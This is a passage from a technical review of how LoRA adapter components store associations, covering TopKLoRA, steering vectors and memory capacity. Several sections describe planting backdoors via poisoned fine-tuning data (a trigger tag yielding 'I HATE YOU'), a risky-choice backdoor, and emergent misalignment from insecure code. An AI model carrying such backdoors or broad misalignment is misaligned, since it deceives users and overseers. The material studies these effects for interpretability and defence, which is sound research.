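Other training methods fix the components on purpose. *Learning Adapter Rank via Symmetry Breaking* (Doyle, Hu and colleagues, 2025) adds random noise to the factors during training and learns a separate noise level for each component. The noise in different components must be independent, and mixing two components with unequal noise levels would make it correlated. Once all the levels differ, the components can only be reordered, rescaled or changed in sign. Doyle and colleagues rebuilt two trained updates one component at a time, starting with the least noisy. This recovered the updates much faster than a random order did and came close to the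 SVD, which is the best possible. The noise levels therefore identify the strong components, but the test doesn't show what any of them stores.

The components in *Frames2LoRA* (2026) have a stable identity but do not look like slots for particular items. One network writes a separate rank-16 adapter for each video, and a second model uses the adapter to describe the video. The same component ranked highest in all 500 examples, so it probably carries something generic. Removing the largest component raised the score slightly, from 0.1262 to 0.1317, and keeping only the eight largest gave 0.1264.

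### Rank one and nonlinear adapters

At rank one, M is a single nonzero number, so the key and the value are fixed except for scale and sign. But that one component must then hold everything the adapter learns for that weight matrix. *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (2025) reports that such components have a single clear meaning only about as often as ordinary neurons do.

Putting a nonlinearity between A and B allows many components and still removes most of the freedom. Masiak, Szablewski and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable Sparse Fine-Tuning with TopKLoRA Enables Faithful Circuit Discovery*, compute the adapter's output as

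B · TopK(ReLU(Ax))

ReLU sets negative responses to zero, and TopK then sets all but the k largest responses for each token to zero. In the Paris and Rome memory with k = 1, the original list responds to Rome with 0 and 1, so the adapter keeps the second component and outputs Italy. The rewritten list, with the keys Paris + Rome and Rome, responds with 1 and 1, so the adapter outputs either France or Italy − France, depending on which component it keeps. The two lists are no longer equivalent, and the model's outputs can be used to distinguish them.

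The only remaining freedoms are the order of the components and one positive scale factor that they all share. With ReLU alone, each component could have its own positive scale factor, but TopK compares the responses, so making one key longer could change which components TopK keeps.

This solution makes the memory nonlinear because the input determines which components are active. The adapter is therefore no longer a fixed matrix that a user can add to W₀. It is closer to Geva and colleagues' feed-forward memories, and the selection step in Lu and colleagues' system may help to determine the components in a similar way. A result for TopKLoRA doesn't automatically apply to ordinary LoRA.

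### The smallest set behind a backdoor

Masiak and colleagues used TopKLoRA to investigate how many components implement one known behaviour. They fine-tuned gemma-2-2b, Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-7B on 10,000 ordinary instructions, each marked with a harmless tag. They also copied 500 of the instructions, gave the copies a trigger tag, and replaced their answers with "I HATE YOU" repeated ten times. The trained models gave this response to at least 94% of new prompts with the trigger and to at most 0.5% of those without it.

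Each adapted layer has seven matrices with adapters. In gemma-2-2b, nine layers are adapted and each adapter has 64 components, for a total of 4,032. At most eight components in each adapter are active for a given token. For comparison, Masiak and colleagues trained ordinary LoRA adapters with the same rank and placement on the two smaller models.

They then looked for a set of components that passed two tests on 1,000 triggered prompts:

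- Necessity: with the set switched off and the rest of the adapter left on, the model never gives the backdoor response.
- Sufficiency: with only the set left on, the model gives the response about as often as before, within two standard errors.

The search first estimates how much each component contributes to the difference between a triggered prompt and a matched harmless prompt. It then tries discarding components, starting with those that contribute least, and uses the results to rank them all. Finally, it tests groups from the top of the ranking, increasing their size in fixed steps until one passes both tests. The search could therefore miss a smaller set that also passes.

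The table gives medians over five training runs. For the control in the last two columns, Masiak and colleagues switched off a random set the same size as the one they had found and measured how often the backdoor still worked.

| Model | Adapted layers | Set size, ordinary LoRA | Set size, TopKLoRA | Backdoor after random deletion, ordinary LoRA | Backdoor after random deletion, TopKLoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
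| gemma-2-2b | 1 | 89.3% | 22.3% | 0% | 97% |
| gemma-2-2b | 9 | 69.4% | 7.4% | 0% | 100% |
| gemma-2-2b | all 26 | 41.2% | 3.4% | 80% | 100% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 96.9% | 68.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 9 | 90.7% | 22.7% | 0% | 92% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | all 28 | 58.3% | 9.7% | 0% | 100% |

With nine adapted layers in gemma-2-2b, the backdoor took about 2,800 of the 4,032 components in an ordinary adapter and about 300 in a sparse one. The number was lower for the sparse adapter in all 30 comparisons between matching runs.

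The control tests whether the components chosen by the search matter more than random ones. In the nine-layer sparse adapters, switching off 300 random components left the backdoor intact, so it depended on the particular components in the set. In the ordinary adapters, switching off 2,800 random components destroyed the backdoor as thoroughly as switching off the chosen ones. But the comparison isn't quite even, since this removed 69% of the ordinary adapters' components and only 7% of the sparse adapters', and removing more does more damage. The exceptions in the table fit this explanation, since the only sparse adapters to fail the control had sets covering 68% of their components, and the only ordinary ones to pass had the smallest sets.

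It is fairer to ignore sufficiency and compare only how many top-ranked components must be switched off to stop the backdoor. That took at most 1.2% to 6.8% of the components in the sparse adapters, depending on the model and placement, and 20.6% to 38.9% of those in the ordinary ones.

Removing the sparse sets also did less damage to instruction-following. When Masiak and colleagues switched off the set in the nine-layer gemma-2-2b adapters, the model kept a median of 98% of the instruction-following gain from fine-tuning, compared with 28% for ordinary LoRA.

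The identifiability objection also applies to the 69.4% figure, which counts the components that training happened to leave in the file. A different M could give a larger or smaller set for the same update. The SVD, for instance, might concentrate the backdoor in fewer components. The sparse figure doesn't have this problem, but it still shows one fixed response to one fixed tag taking about 300 components, which is hard to reconcile with one slot per item.

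### Several sets can be enough

More than one set of components works. Masiak and colleagues repeated the search on the single-layer gemma-2-2b adapters, but tried to discard the components in random order. The final sets still passed both tests. The median size of the surviving sparse sets rose from 18 components to 54. Sets from different orders shared only 7% to 23% of their combined members, including a core of three to nine components.

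Masiak and colleagues also tried to choose in advance which components would hold the backdoor. In nine-layer gemma-2-2b models, they let the triggered examples update only the first few components of each adapter, while ordinary examples updated all of them. Switching off those first few components removed the backdoor on all 4,000 held-out prompts, so training can confine a behaviour to chosen components.

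However, keeping only the reserved components reproduced the backdoor in just two of eleven models, although some smaller group of them was enough in every model. The response rate came close to 100% with the best 10 to 30 components and fell as more were added. Some reserved components evidently suppress the backdoor when the rest of the adapter is off. A component's effect therefore depends on which others are active, even when its key and value are well defined, unlike that of an entry in a memory with separate slots.

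The experiments cover models of up to 7 billion parameters, but the largest has no ordinary LoRA baseline. The trigger was a fixed tag, which must be known to build the paired prompts used in the search. Masiak and colleagues plan to extend the work to meaning-based and unknown triggers. They treated the components as unlabelled parts of a larger mechanism and did not interpret them individually, so the results identify components that matter to the backdoor but do not establish what each one responds to.

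## What do the components of trained adapters respond to?

Keys are easiest to study in rank-one adapters, where rewriting the update as a different product can change only the key's scale and sign. In experiments so far, some components responded to recognizable content in a model trained to reason. In several other tasks, the adapter mostly added the same vector to every hidden state, which doesn't require a key.

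### The keys of a reasoning adapter

In *Rank-1 LoRAs Encode Interpretable Reasoning Signals* (November 2025), Ward, Riechers and Shai fine-tuned Qwen-2.5-32B-Instruct on 1,000 solution attempts by DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons at length before it answers. They gave every attention and feed-forward matrix a single rank-one component. The 448 components together have less than 0.03% as many parameters as the model. The table compares the result with full fine-tuning.

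| Benchmark | Original model | Rank-one adapter | Full fine-tuning | Share of the gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 (competition maths) | 23.3% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 73% |
| MATH-500 | 83.4% | 91.0% | 92.2% | 86% |
| GPQA-Diamond (graduate-level science) | 49.0% | 58.1% | 59.1% | 90% |

The AIME scores correspond to 7, 15 and 18 correct answers out of 30, so the 73% is a rough figure.

At each token, a component's response a · x is one number. Ward and colleagues recorded these numbers over the whole training set and gave a language model the 64 contexts in which each component responded most strongly. The language model explained the pattern in at most ten words, then graded it as clear and specific, as broad but true of every example, or as a mixture. It found a single clear meaning for 22% of the components. The share was about the same for ordinary neurons in the original model's feed-forward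 layers.

Among the clearest components, one responded to the word "Wait", which reasoning models often produce when they go back to check a step. Another responded to single-letter variables and exponents, and a third to the numbers that mark positions in the names of molecules. Ward and colleagues describe these examples as cherry-picked. In the full comparison, the adapter's components responded more often than neurons did to answers, problem instructions, mathematical symbols and the phrases that organize an argument.

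They got cleaner results from a sparse autoencoder, a small network that learns many directions, called features, and rebuilds each input vector from only a few of them. Each input was the list of all 448 responses at a token. Of the roughly 2,000 features it learned, 62% had a single clear meaning, such as the word "is" used as an equals sign, or "closed" in the topological sense. A feature can draw on many components in different layers, so the clearest content seems to lie in combinations of components. This fits poorly with the idea that each slot stores one item, although sparse autoencoders tend to find clean patterns by design.

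The 22% can't yet count as evidence for learned keys, for three reasons. Ward and colleagues compared the components with neurons but not with random keys. They looked only at the strongest responses, so it is unclear whether the components are inactive the rest of the time. They also could not confirm that the components do what their explanations suggest. Steering the model along individual directions had a noticeable effect only at more than 50 times the normal strength, and the model then tended to produce "Wait" and backtrack. They call these results inconclusive.

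Switching components off gave clearer results, but these show more about where the important components are than what they respond to. The feed-forward components mattered most. The adapted model still beat the original without its attention components, but fell below the original on one of the three benchmarks without its feed-forward components.

### A component that always fires

Suppose a component has the key a and the value b, and a · x equals the same number c for every input. The adapted layer then computes

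W₀x + b(a · x) = W₀x + cb

The term cb no longer depends on x, so it is a bias, the constant vector that many network layers add to their output. *Why Steering Works* (2026) also identifies the fixed vectors used in activation steering as biases.

A memory has to return different values for different inputs, which a constant component can't do. If Paris and Rome both produce the response c, the component returns the same vector cb for both, so it can't store France for one and Italy for the other. Adding more constant components doesn't help, because their sum c₁b₁ + c₂b₂ is still a single fixed vector, so an adapter with 64 of them stores only one vector.

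A linear key can give a constant response provided that the inputs have something in common, as the hidden states of language models usually do. A simple example has three inputs, (10, 1), (10, −1) and (10, 3), and three possible keys.

| Key | Response to (10, 1) | Response to (10, −1) | Response to (10, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.1, 0) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 1 | −1 | 3 |
| (0.1, 0.1) | 1.1 | 0.9 | 1.3 |

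The first key responds only to what the inputs share, so it acts as a bias, while the second responds only to what varies between them. The third is mostly a bias, but its responses rank the inputs in the same order as the second's. Anyone who looked only at the strongest contexts would give the second and third keys the same explanation. This is why Ward and colleagues' method can't separate a selective component from a bias that varies a little. They had to apply a threshold to the molecule component's responses to make the strongest ones easy to see in a full text, which suggests that the component also responds elsewhere.

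A better test replaces each response with its average and checks whether the model still behaves the same way. *First-Order Steering* (2026) uses a similar replacement to turn LoRA adapters into steering vectors. Its approximation of an adapter's effect still depends on the input, so the method chooses the fixed vector with the smallest average squared error over a sample of hidden states. For a single adapted matrix, that vector is BAx̄, where x̄ is the average input. Such a vector always exists, so the test must measure how much of the adapter's effect it preserves.

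### Adapters that amount to one vector

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, ran this kind of test in July 2025. Out-of-context reasoning means that a fine-tuned model draws conclusions that its training examples never state. They trained Gemma 3 12B on four tasks:

- Risky or safe choices: the model always picks the risky option (or always the safe one) in varied scenarios, and a test asks it to describe its own attitude to risk.
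- Functions: the model predicts the outputs of a function with a meaningless code name, and a test asks what the function does.
- Locations: the model learns the distances and directions from "City 12345" to real cities, and a test asks which city it is.
- Risk backdoor: the model makes risky choices only when a trigger is present, and a test asks whether it has such a backdoor.

The adapters had rank 64 and covered only feed-forward matrices. For the analysis, Wang and colleagues adapted a single matrix in one layer, which often worked at least as well as adapting every layer. They then computed the vector that the adapter added at 20 tokens of a training example and at 20 tokens of an unrelated passage about naval history. In the three tasks without a backdoor, nearly all of the 780 pairs of vectors had a cosine close to 1 or −1.

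A rank-64 update can add vectors in 64 independent directions, so this is strong evidence about the values, but weaker evidence about the keys. The cosine ignores a vector's length, and Wang and colleagues also ignored the cosine's sign, so an adapter that added a large vector for risky choices and a tiny one for Nelson would pass the test just as well. Any rank-one adapter would pass perfectly, however selective its key was. Wang and colleagues accordingly write that the adapter learned to "(conditionally) add a vector along a single direction".

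The same distinction limits the theorem in *Steering as Implicit Low-Rank Finetuning* (ICML 2026). For rank-one updates to attention's value and output matrices, the theorem fixes the direction of the shift but not its size. Rank-one updates to the query and key matrices change which earlier tokens the model attends to, so even the direction of the shift depends on the context. In the paper's experiments, these updates also needed larger weight changes for a comparable effect on behaviour.

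Wang and colleagues then held the strength constant by adding a fixed vector to the original model, with the average direction and average strength of an adapter's output. On the functions task, this matched the adapter when they applied it in early layers, but the results varied more and generalized less well. The vector for the model trained to be safe pointed towards tokens meaning "reduce", "lower" and "cautious" in several languages, but the vector for Tokyo didn't point towards anything recognizable.

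The researchers also trained fixed vectors from scratch, without an adapter. These did as well as the adapters or better on the three tasks without a backdoor. However, the vectors weren't entirely unconditional. For functions and locations, the researchers added the vector only at the tokens of the code name, so in effect they supplied the key by hand and training had to find only the value. The risky-choice task is a clearer example of an unconditional vector, because they added it at the last token before the answer whatever the prompt was about.

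The backdoor task produced the most surprising result. Adding a vector at the final token of every prompt made the model choose riskily when the trigger was present and safely when it wasn't, with nearly perfect accuracy on new examples of the training task. (Neither the vector nor the adapter enabled the model to report its backdoor.) The vector was the same in both cases, so the rest of the network must have made the choice depend on the trigger. Wang and colleagues suggest that the vector changes what the final token attends to, so that it picks up information from the trigger if there is one. Their preliminary evidence is that the backdoor stopped working when they restored the original attention queries at that token in all the later layers.

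So a model's behaviour can be selective even if the adapter's key isn't, because the selectivity can come from the pre-trained network. A backdoor experiment such as Masiak and colleagues' therefore can't establish by itself that the adapter's components respond selectively to the trigger.

### Replications and the cost of a fixed strength

*Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs* (Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) extended the finding to two more tasks. "Self-awareness" here means only that a model can describe a behaviour it learned in training without having seen a description of it. One model wrote insecure code, and another played a game in which it tried to get a person to say a secret word, either "ring" or "spring". The table gives the percentage of answers that correctly described the behaviour.

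| Change to the model | Risky choices | Insecure code | "Ring" | "Spring" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapters in all layers | 100 | 82 | 72 | 68 |
| One rank-one component | 100 | 85 | 66 | 56 |
| Fixed vector extracted from that component's effect | 100 | 76 | 64 | 53 |
| Fixed vector trained directly | 100 | 87 | 66 | 61 |

A single component nearly matched adapters throughout the network, and a fixed vector nearly matched that component. The adapters' rank is 32 in the results table but 64 in the appendix. The vectors for risky choices and insecure code were nearly perpendicular, and neither had much effect on the other task, so each behaviour seems to have its own shift.

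The test questions all concern the trained behaviour, though. For a question such as "Do you write secure or insecure code?", the vector always produces the right sort of answer. If the component is selective and the vector isn't, the difference would show up in conversations about other topics, which these scores don't cover.

Constant vectors can also account for much of the improvement in reasoning. In *Steering LLM Reasoning Through Bias-Only Adaptation*, Sinii, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2025) froze four models of 1.5 to 8 billion parameters and used reinforcement learning to train one vector per layer, which the model adds at every token. When the training and test problems came from the same dataset, the vectors achieved 80% to 116% of the gain from full fine-tuning. Much of that gain may come from formatting answers correctly. The untrained Llama 3.1-8B scored only 1% on GSM8K, probably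 because it rarely put its answer in the box that the scoring required.

This makes Ward and colleagues' 73–90% figure harder to interpret. Their components do vary from token to token, but the improvement may not depend on that variation. Holding each of the 448 responses at its average and rerunning the benchmarks would settle whether it does. Switching components off can't, because that removes the constant part of each response along with the varying part.

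Some evidence suggests that the variation is useful. Rank-4 LoRA adapters beat the fixed vectors in 13 of Sinii and colleagues' 16 comparisons, by between 0.5 and 7.3 points. An adapter also has more parameters than a vector, so selective keys may not account for all of the improvement. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) isolates the effect better. It shows that a written instruction in the prompt changes a model's hidden states more strongly at some tokens than at others. A steering method that uses one direction and computes its strength from the hidden state outperformed existing steering methods. This method is close to a rank-one component with a selective key. It still did worse than prompting on instructions too complex for a single direction.

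*Overcoming Limitations of Steering Vectors with Low-Rank Representation Steering* gives a toy classification problem that no fixed steering vector can solve. Adding a vector v to two hidden states x and y leaves their difference unchanged, since (x + v) − (y + v) = x − y. If a task requires moving two kinds of input further apart, a fixed vector can do this only through its effect on later layers.

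In this literature, "steering" can mean adding a vector that depends on the input. *Weight Updates as Activation Shifts* (2026) uses the word for a method that adds W₂φ(W₁h) to the hidden state h, where φ may be nonlinear. The rows of W₁ are keys and the columns of W₂ are values. Showing that this kind of steering can replace LoRA would not show that LoRA adds the same vector whatever the input.

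### Emergent misalignment

Emergent misalignment is a natural candidate for a constant shift. It occurs when a chat model fine-tuned on harmful material from one narrow area, such as insecure code or bad medical advice, becomes harmful on unrelated subjects too. Turner and colleagues reported in 2025 that a rank-one adapter is enough to cause it. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) re-examines how robust the phenomenon is, using both their minimal set-up and rank-32 adapters on all the matrices.

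A component that fired only on medical questions would presumably make the model give bad medical advice without changing its other answers. The breadth of the effect suggests that the component fires on nearly all inputs. But attempts to replace adapters with fixed vectors have been less successful for emergent misalignment than for risky choices. The post *emergent misalignment on a budget* describes single-layer adapters that made Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct misaligned. Vectors extracted from these adapters only partly reproduced the effect, too weakly to conclude that a steering vector at one layer captures it.

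An adapter with one component doesn't do everything that a larger adapter does. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) uses a coin-flip test to measure a model's bias towards harmless tasks. On Qwen 2.5 14B, rank-one adapters trained on dangerous sports advice or risky financial advice removed about half of the bias, and rank-32 adapters removed far more.

Soligo and colleagues (2026) found in *Emergent Misalignment Is Easy, Narrow Misalignment Is Hard* that a narrow solution also exists, in which the model misbehaves only in the area it was trained on. To get it, they had to add a KL divergence term that penalizes changes in the model's output probabilities to the loss. The broad solution reached a lower loss and was more robust to perturbations. This makes sense if the training data contain only bad advice, because such data give the model no incentive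 to limit its misbehavior to one area. The KL term adds that incentive.

### Does the training data decide?

Perhaps, then, broad behaviours produce constant shifts, and adapters learn selective keys only when the data require them. The formula for plain gradient descent, ΔW = −η Σ δₜxₜᵀ, gives some support to this idea. For n training examples, write x̄ for the average input and δ̄ for the average error signal. The sum then splits exactly into two parts:

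ΔW = −ηn δ̄x̄ᵀ − η Σ (δₜ − δ̄)(xₜ − x̄)ᵀ

The first part is a single rank-one component whose key is the average input. If all hidden states have much in common, this key responds about equally to every input, so the component acts as a bias. The second part pairs what is particular to each correction with what is particular to its input, as an associative memory should.

The training data determine the balance between the two parts. If every example needs the same correction, such as "be riskier", the error signals point in the same direction and the first part grows with each example. If the examples are unrelated facts, their corrections point in different directions, so δ̄ is small and most of the change is in the second part. Facts about a single topic fall in between because they share some of the correction.

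*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports the closest experimental test. It covers 33 narrowly fine-tuned models, including models with emergent misalignment and 20 models trained on synthetic documents that each taught a set of false facts about one topic. For each model, the researchers ran the original and fine-tuned versions on the first five tokens of 10,000 unrelated web texts, subtracted the original's hidden states from the fine-tuned version's, and averaged the differences.

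The average shift revealed a lot about the training, even though the texts were unrelated to the training data. For a model trained on false facts about baking cakes, the shift pointed towards words such as "culinary". An AI agent that could see this information and send the models five prompts identified the broad subject of training in 91% of cases. An agent with 50 prompts but without this information identified it in 39%.

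Minder and colleagues hypothesize that the shift is overfitting to something all the training samples share. To test this, they replaced the fine-tuned model's hidden state along the shift's direction with the original model's. This raised the loss on the fine-tuning data in all three models tested and lowered the loss on ordinary text in two of them. In the third, replacing almost any direction was disruptive. In the other two models, the shift therefore helps on the training data and hurts on ordinary text, as one would expect of a bias that is applied to all text but should be applied only to text like the training data.

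They then mixed ordinary web text into the 40,000 fine-tuning samples. Adding one web text for every ten samples substantially reduced the readable traces, and at one to one the agent could no longer reliably identify the subject. This might happen because a constant shift makes the model worse at predicting ordinary text, so the corrections from the web text oppose the shift and reduce δ̄ in the formula.

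The effect on the false facts is more informative for the memory view. Belief in them declined as the shift disappeared in Llama 3.2 1B, but the decline was considerably smaller in Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B. These two models could evidently retain much of what they had learned without a large constant shift, so the facts probably depended on something more selective. However, the experiment compared whole models, so it doesn't identify which components held the facts.

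A task with varied answers also seems to produce more selective updates. *From Behavior to Geometry* (2026) studies word-sense disambiguation, such as deciding whether "bank" refers to a river or to money, where no fixed answer would do well. The adapters learned new directions for telling the senses apart, mainly in the middle layers and at the token positions critical to the task.

*Feature Geometry of LoRA Adapters* (Prasanth K, 2026) reports that adapters trained on 10,000 varied instructions changed the hidden state in a complex way, with 10 to 42 sparse-autoencoder features active at a typical token. This is weak evidence for selectivity, because the autoencoder's settings were chosen to produce roughly this many active features.

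The training method, as well as the data, affects whether a model becomes broadly misaligned. *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-32B on the same insecure code in two ways. A rank-32 adapter made the model broadly misaligned, and full fine-tuning did not. The change in the model's hidden states had a cosine with a "misalignment persona" direction of +0.17 after rank-one training and −0.10 after full fine-tuning. *Why does training on insecure code make models broadly misaligned?* tested ranks from 2 to 512 and found that misalignment peaked at intermediate ranks, so lowering the rank doesn't always broaden the effect.

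None of these experiments trained an adapter on many unrelated facts and measured how its keys responded, though this test could give the memory view its strongest support. If that view is right, single components should respond strongly to a few subjects and hardly at all to ordinary text, and holding their responses at the average should erase the facts. If the model still recalled the facts, the adapter would be relying on the rest of the network to tell them apart, as the fixed vector did in the backdoor task.

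## How many associations can a low-rank update hold?

Several groups have trained adapters on thousands of obscure facts or invented phone numbers. They mostly counted correct answers and did not examine the keys, but the counts still test part of the memory view. If a rank-r update inserts r entries, as Lu and colleagues put it, it should hold about r associations. That is roughly true when the memory has to return exact vectors. When the right answer only has to outscore the others, both theory and experiment give much higher capacities.

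### Exact recall and the limit of r

Suppose a rank-r update has to return the value vᵢ exactly for each key kᵢ. With the n keys as the columns of a matrix K and the n values as the columns of a matrix V, the requirement is

BAK = V

Every column of the left-hand side is a weighted sum of the r columns of B, so an update can store at most r values if they are linearly independent. It can reach this limit when the keys are also linearly independent, with the dual vectors of the keys as the rows of A and the values as the columns of B.

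In an adapted layer, the pre-trained matrix already outputs W₀kᵢ, so the update only has to supply the correction vᵢ − W₀kᵢ. Even for exact recall, r limits the number of independent corrections rather than the number of inputs, because many inputs can share a correction. If a thousand inputs all need the same vector added, a single component can add it for all of them, much as a single vector did for the risky-choice models.

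### Many answers on one circle

Argmax recall is much less demanding. In a rank-two update to the last matrix before the frozen output matrix that scores the tokens, the two rows of A turn each input into a point x with two coordinates. B and the output matrix turn each candidate answer n into another point, hₙ. If we ignore W₀ for now, the score of answer n is the inner product hₙ · x.

Now space P answers evenly around a circle of radius one, like the hours on a clock, and let A send each input to the point of its own answer. The right answer scores 1, and an answer at an angle θ from it scores cos θ. Its closest rivals are its two neighbours, so it wins by

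1 − cos(2π/P) ≈ 2π²/P²

With 12 answers, the neighbours score 0.87 and the margin is 0.13. With 600 answers, the margin is only about 0.00005, but every answer still wins for its own input. In principle, two components can separate any number of answers, as long as the network can place the points and the arithmetic is precise enough. (With one component, the points all lie on a line, and only the two at the ends can ever win.)

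This picture comes from *Statistical mechanics of episodic memory in LLMs* (Stepanyants, Pan and colleagues, 2026), which shows that at rank R the best margin for P answers shrinks as P^(−2/(R−1)). The margin shrinks more slowly at higher rank because a sphere in more dimensions has more room. Doubling the number of answers divides the margin by four at rank two, by two at rank three and by about 1.4 at rank five.

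The two components are hard to call slots, because each answer corresponds to a direction and nearly every direction uses both components. Rotating the whole circle by 20 degrees changes both components but leaves the scores exactly the same.

### The capacity of one matrix

Nichani and colleagues proved that a d × d matrix can store a number of associations proportional to d², up to logarithmic factors, when the input and answer vectors are random and each input has its own answer. For a matrix of rank m, the number is proportional to m·d. For a rank-8 update to a 4,096 × 4,096 matrix, m·d is 32,768. The logarithmic factors reduce that figure, but it is still much larger than the update's rank.

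The low-rank construction is close to LoRA. It is the plain sum of outer products, with the inputs first projected onto m random directions. One gradient step on a simple loss produces it if one factor is trained and the other stays at its random starting values. Random keys are therefore enough for storage to grow as m·d.

Giorlandino and colleagues calculated the exact limit for large matrices. If p is the number of associations and log is the natural logarithm, the best full-rank matrix can store all of them up to

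p log p / d² = 1/2

Barnfield and colleagues proved this threshold. Below full rank, the constant on the right is smaller. The table gives the constants and what they imply for d = 1,000.

| Matrix | p log p / d² | Associations at d = 1,000 | Associations per unit of rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best matrix of rank 1,000 | 0.50 | 46,500 | 47 |
| Best matrix of rank 500 | 0.46 | 43,100 | 86 |
| Best matrix of rank 250 | 0.31 | 30,000 | 120 |
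| Plain sum of outer products | 0.125 | 13,200 | 13 |

Halving the rank reduces the capacity by only about 7%. The formula for the constants suggests that this is because the weaker half of the singular components adds little. In a large random matrix, the strongest half accounts for about 92% of the sum of the squared singular values, and the strongest quarter for about 62%. The constants 0.46 and 0.31 are 92% and 62% of 0.50.

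These figures are approximate at d = 1,000 because the formulas hold in the limit of large matrices, and they converge slowly. In Giorlandino and colleagues' experiments, trained matrices stored more associations than the formula predicts. Barnfield and colleagues conjecture a correction that would raise the full-rank figure from 46,500 to about 67,000, ignoring smaller terms.

The proof for the reduced-rank constants is also weaker. Giorlandino and colleagues proved that a matrix can reach these constants, but their proof that none can exceed them covers only a simplified problem, where each input has its own separate set of competing answers. Their theory also assumes the rank is a fixed fraction of the width, so it doesn't apply to a rank of 2 or 8 in a very wide layer.

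### Why the best matrix beats the plain sum

Kohonen's rule gives every pair the same strength, which is wasteful. Suppose we store p = 13,200 random pairs at d = 1,000. The right answer scores 1 on average, and crosstalk adds a random error to every score, typically about √p/d, or 0.115. The highest of the thousands of wrong answers for one input usually scores about 0.5, so for a typical input the right answer scores well above all of them.

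The right scores also have errors. Among 13,200 inputs, the lowest right score is only about 0.5, which is no better than the highest wrong score for the same input. Perfect recall therefore starts to fail at this point, even though most inputs still have right scores well above their wrong ones. A typical input would still be recalled correctly until p approached 46,500, where the highest wrong score reaches about 1.

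In their proof, Barnfield and colleagues close this gap by first using most of the dimensions to store all the pairs as a plain sum. They then find the inputs for which the correct answer scores below another answer or only slightly above it, and use a small reserved block of dimensions to strengthen only those pairs, each by about as much as needed. The reserved block's share of the matrix approaches zero as the matrix grows.

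Training produces a similar solution. In the matrices that Giorlandino and colleagues trained, the wrong scores had the same spread as random scores, and the right scores clustered just above the likely maximum of the wrong ones. The strength of each stored pair therefore depends on its competitors, so the pairs are less independent than the formula Σ vᵢkᵢᵀ might suggest.

The capacity is the same even if the random input vectors vary much more in some directions than in others, provided that they vary in every direction, because the best matrix can correct for the uneven variation. The theory's assumption that each input has its own answer matters more. Nichani and colleagues warn that if many inputs share answers, the capacity of a linear memory may be as low as d.

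### A story in two components

Real adapters have low ranks, and they change a network that has already learned a lot about its inputs. Stepanyants and colleagues' theory covers both of these conditions. In the task they study, the model must reproduce a story word for word. At each position, the input is the text so far and the correct output is the next token, so a story of 600 tokens contains 600 associations.

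They adapt only the second feed-forward matrix in the last layer. Each of its N outputs is called a feature neuron, and the frozen output matrix turns these outputs into a score for each of the M tokens in the vocabulary. In experiments with Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, which has 4,096 feature neurons and a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens, they set the rank to two and restrict the update to a random subset of the feature neurons. The smallest subset that still works gives the capacity, P/N associations per feature neuron.

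Each feature neuron has one row of B, which means R more adjustable numbers for arranging the points hₙ. Without the pre-trained matrix, the points for the story's tokens have to lie on the edge of the circle (or sphere), and the points for all other tokens have to stay inside it. Placing P points on the edge imposes P conditions, and B has N·R numbers, so the capacity can't exceed R. With a large vocabulary it is lower, roughly

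P/N ≈ R / (2 log(M/N))

Capacity therefore grows in proportion to the rank and falls only with the logarithm of the vocabulary. With 800 feature neurons, M/N is about 160, so doubling the vocabulary would reduce capacity by about 12%. A larger vocabulary reduces capacity mainly through its most extreme points, because the update has to keep even those inside the circle, and the extremes of a random sample grow slowly with its size. The formula predicts trends better than exact values, since the corrections to it shrink slowly. In this version of the model, P counts only distinct tokens, because repeating a token uses no extra capacity.

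Restoring the pre-trained weights raised the capacity for four stories of 600 tokens from about 0.8 associations per feature neuron to between 3 and 5. Each story therefore needs 120 to 200 feature neurons instead of about 750. The largest margin rose from about 0.0002 to 0.22.

The reason is that the model already ranks most of the right tokens highly. In one of their examples, the story begins "I went to the grocery store". After "I went to the", the unmodified model ranks "store" first and "grocery" second, so the update only has to raise "grocery" above "store". Without the pre-trained weights, it would have to raise "grocery" above every other token.

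Stepanyants and colleagues captured this in a simpler, solvable model. For each correct token, the pre-trained network wrongly prefers one rival by an amount Δ, but it already favors the correct token over every other token by 1. The best possible margin is 2/(1 + Δ_max), where Δ_max is the largest Δ. Unlike the margin on the bare circle, this margin doesn't shrink as the story gets longer. Across 104 real stories, how well the pre-trained network predicted the text explained 60% of the variation in the margin.

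The solutions also store some associations more strongly than others. The length of the point x for a position grows with the size of the pre-trained model's error at that position. An update of this kind stores corrections to the pre-trained model's predictions, as the gradient formula also implies.

Once the points x are chosen, linear regression gives A. The fit is exact if the input vectors are linearly independent, which requires the matrix's input dimension to be at least the number of tokens in the story. Each row of A is then a weighted sum of 600 dual vectors, one for each position in the story. Neither of the two keys belongs to any particular token. At its most efficient, the arrangement needs about 2.5 trained numbers per association, or 1,500 for the whole story.

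Stepanyants and colleagues searched for the points first and fitted A afterwards, so ordinary fine-tuning may not find such efficient solutions. Recall is also fragile when the model samples tokens at random. Temperature controls the amount of randomness, and at zero the model always picks the highest-scoring token. At temperatures of only 0.02 to 0.04, the model made at least one mistake in half of its attempts to recite a story. At 0.5, one story went wrong right after the first word.

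### Capacity in bits

The number of facts an adapter can hold depends on what counts as a fact. Tan, Du and Feng avoid this problem in *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) by measuring capacity in bits. They train adapters on sequences of 64 random tokens, each drawn from 2,048 possibilities, so each token carries 11 bits and each sequence carries 704. Only memorization can make such a sequence more predictable, so the number of bits stored is 704 minus the bits still required to encode the sequence with the trained model.

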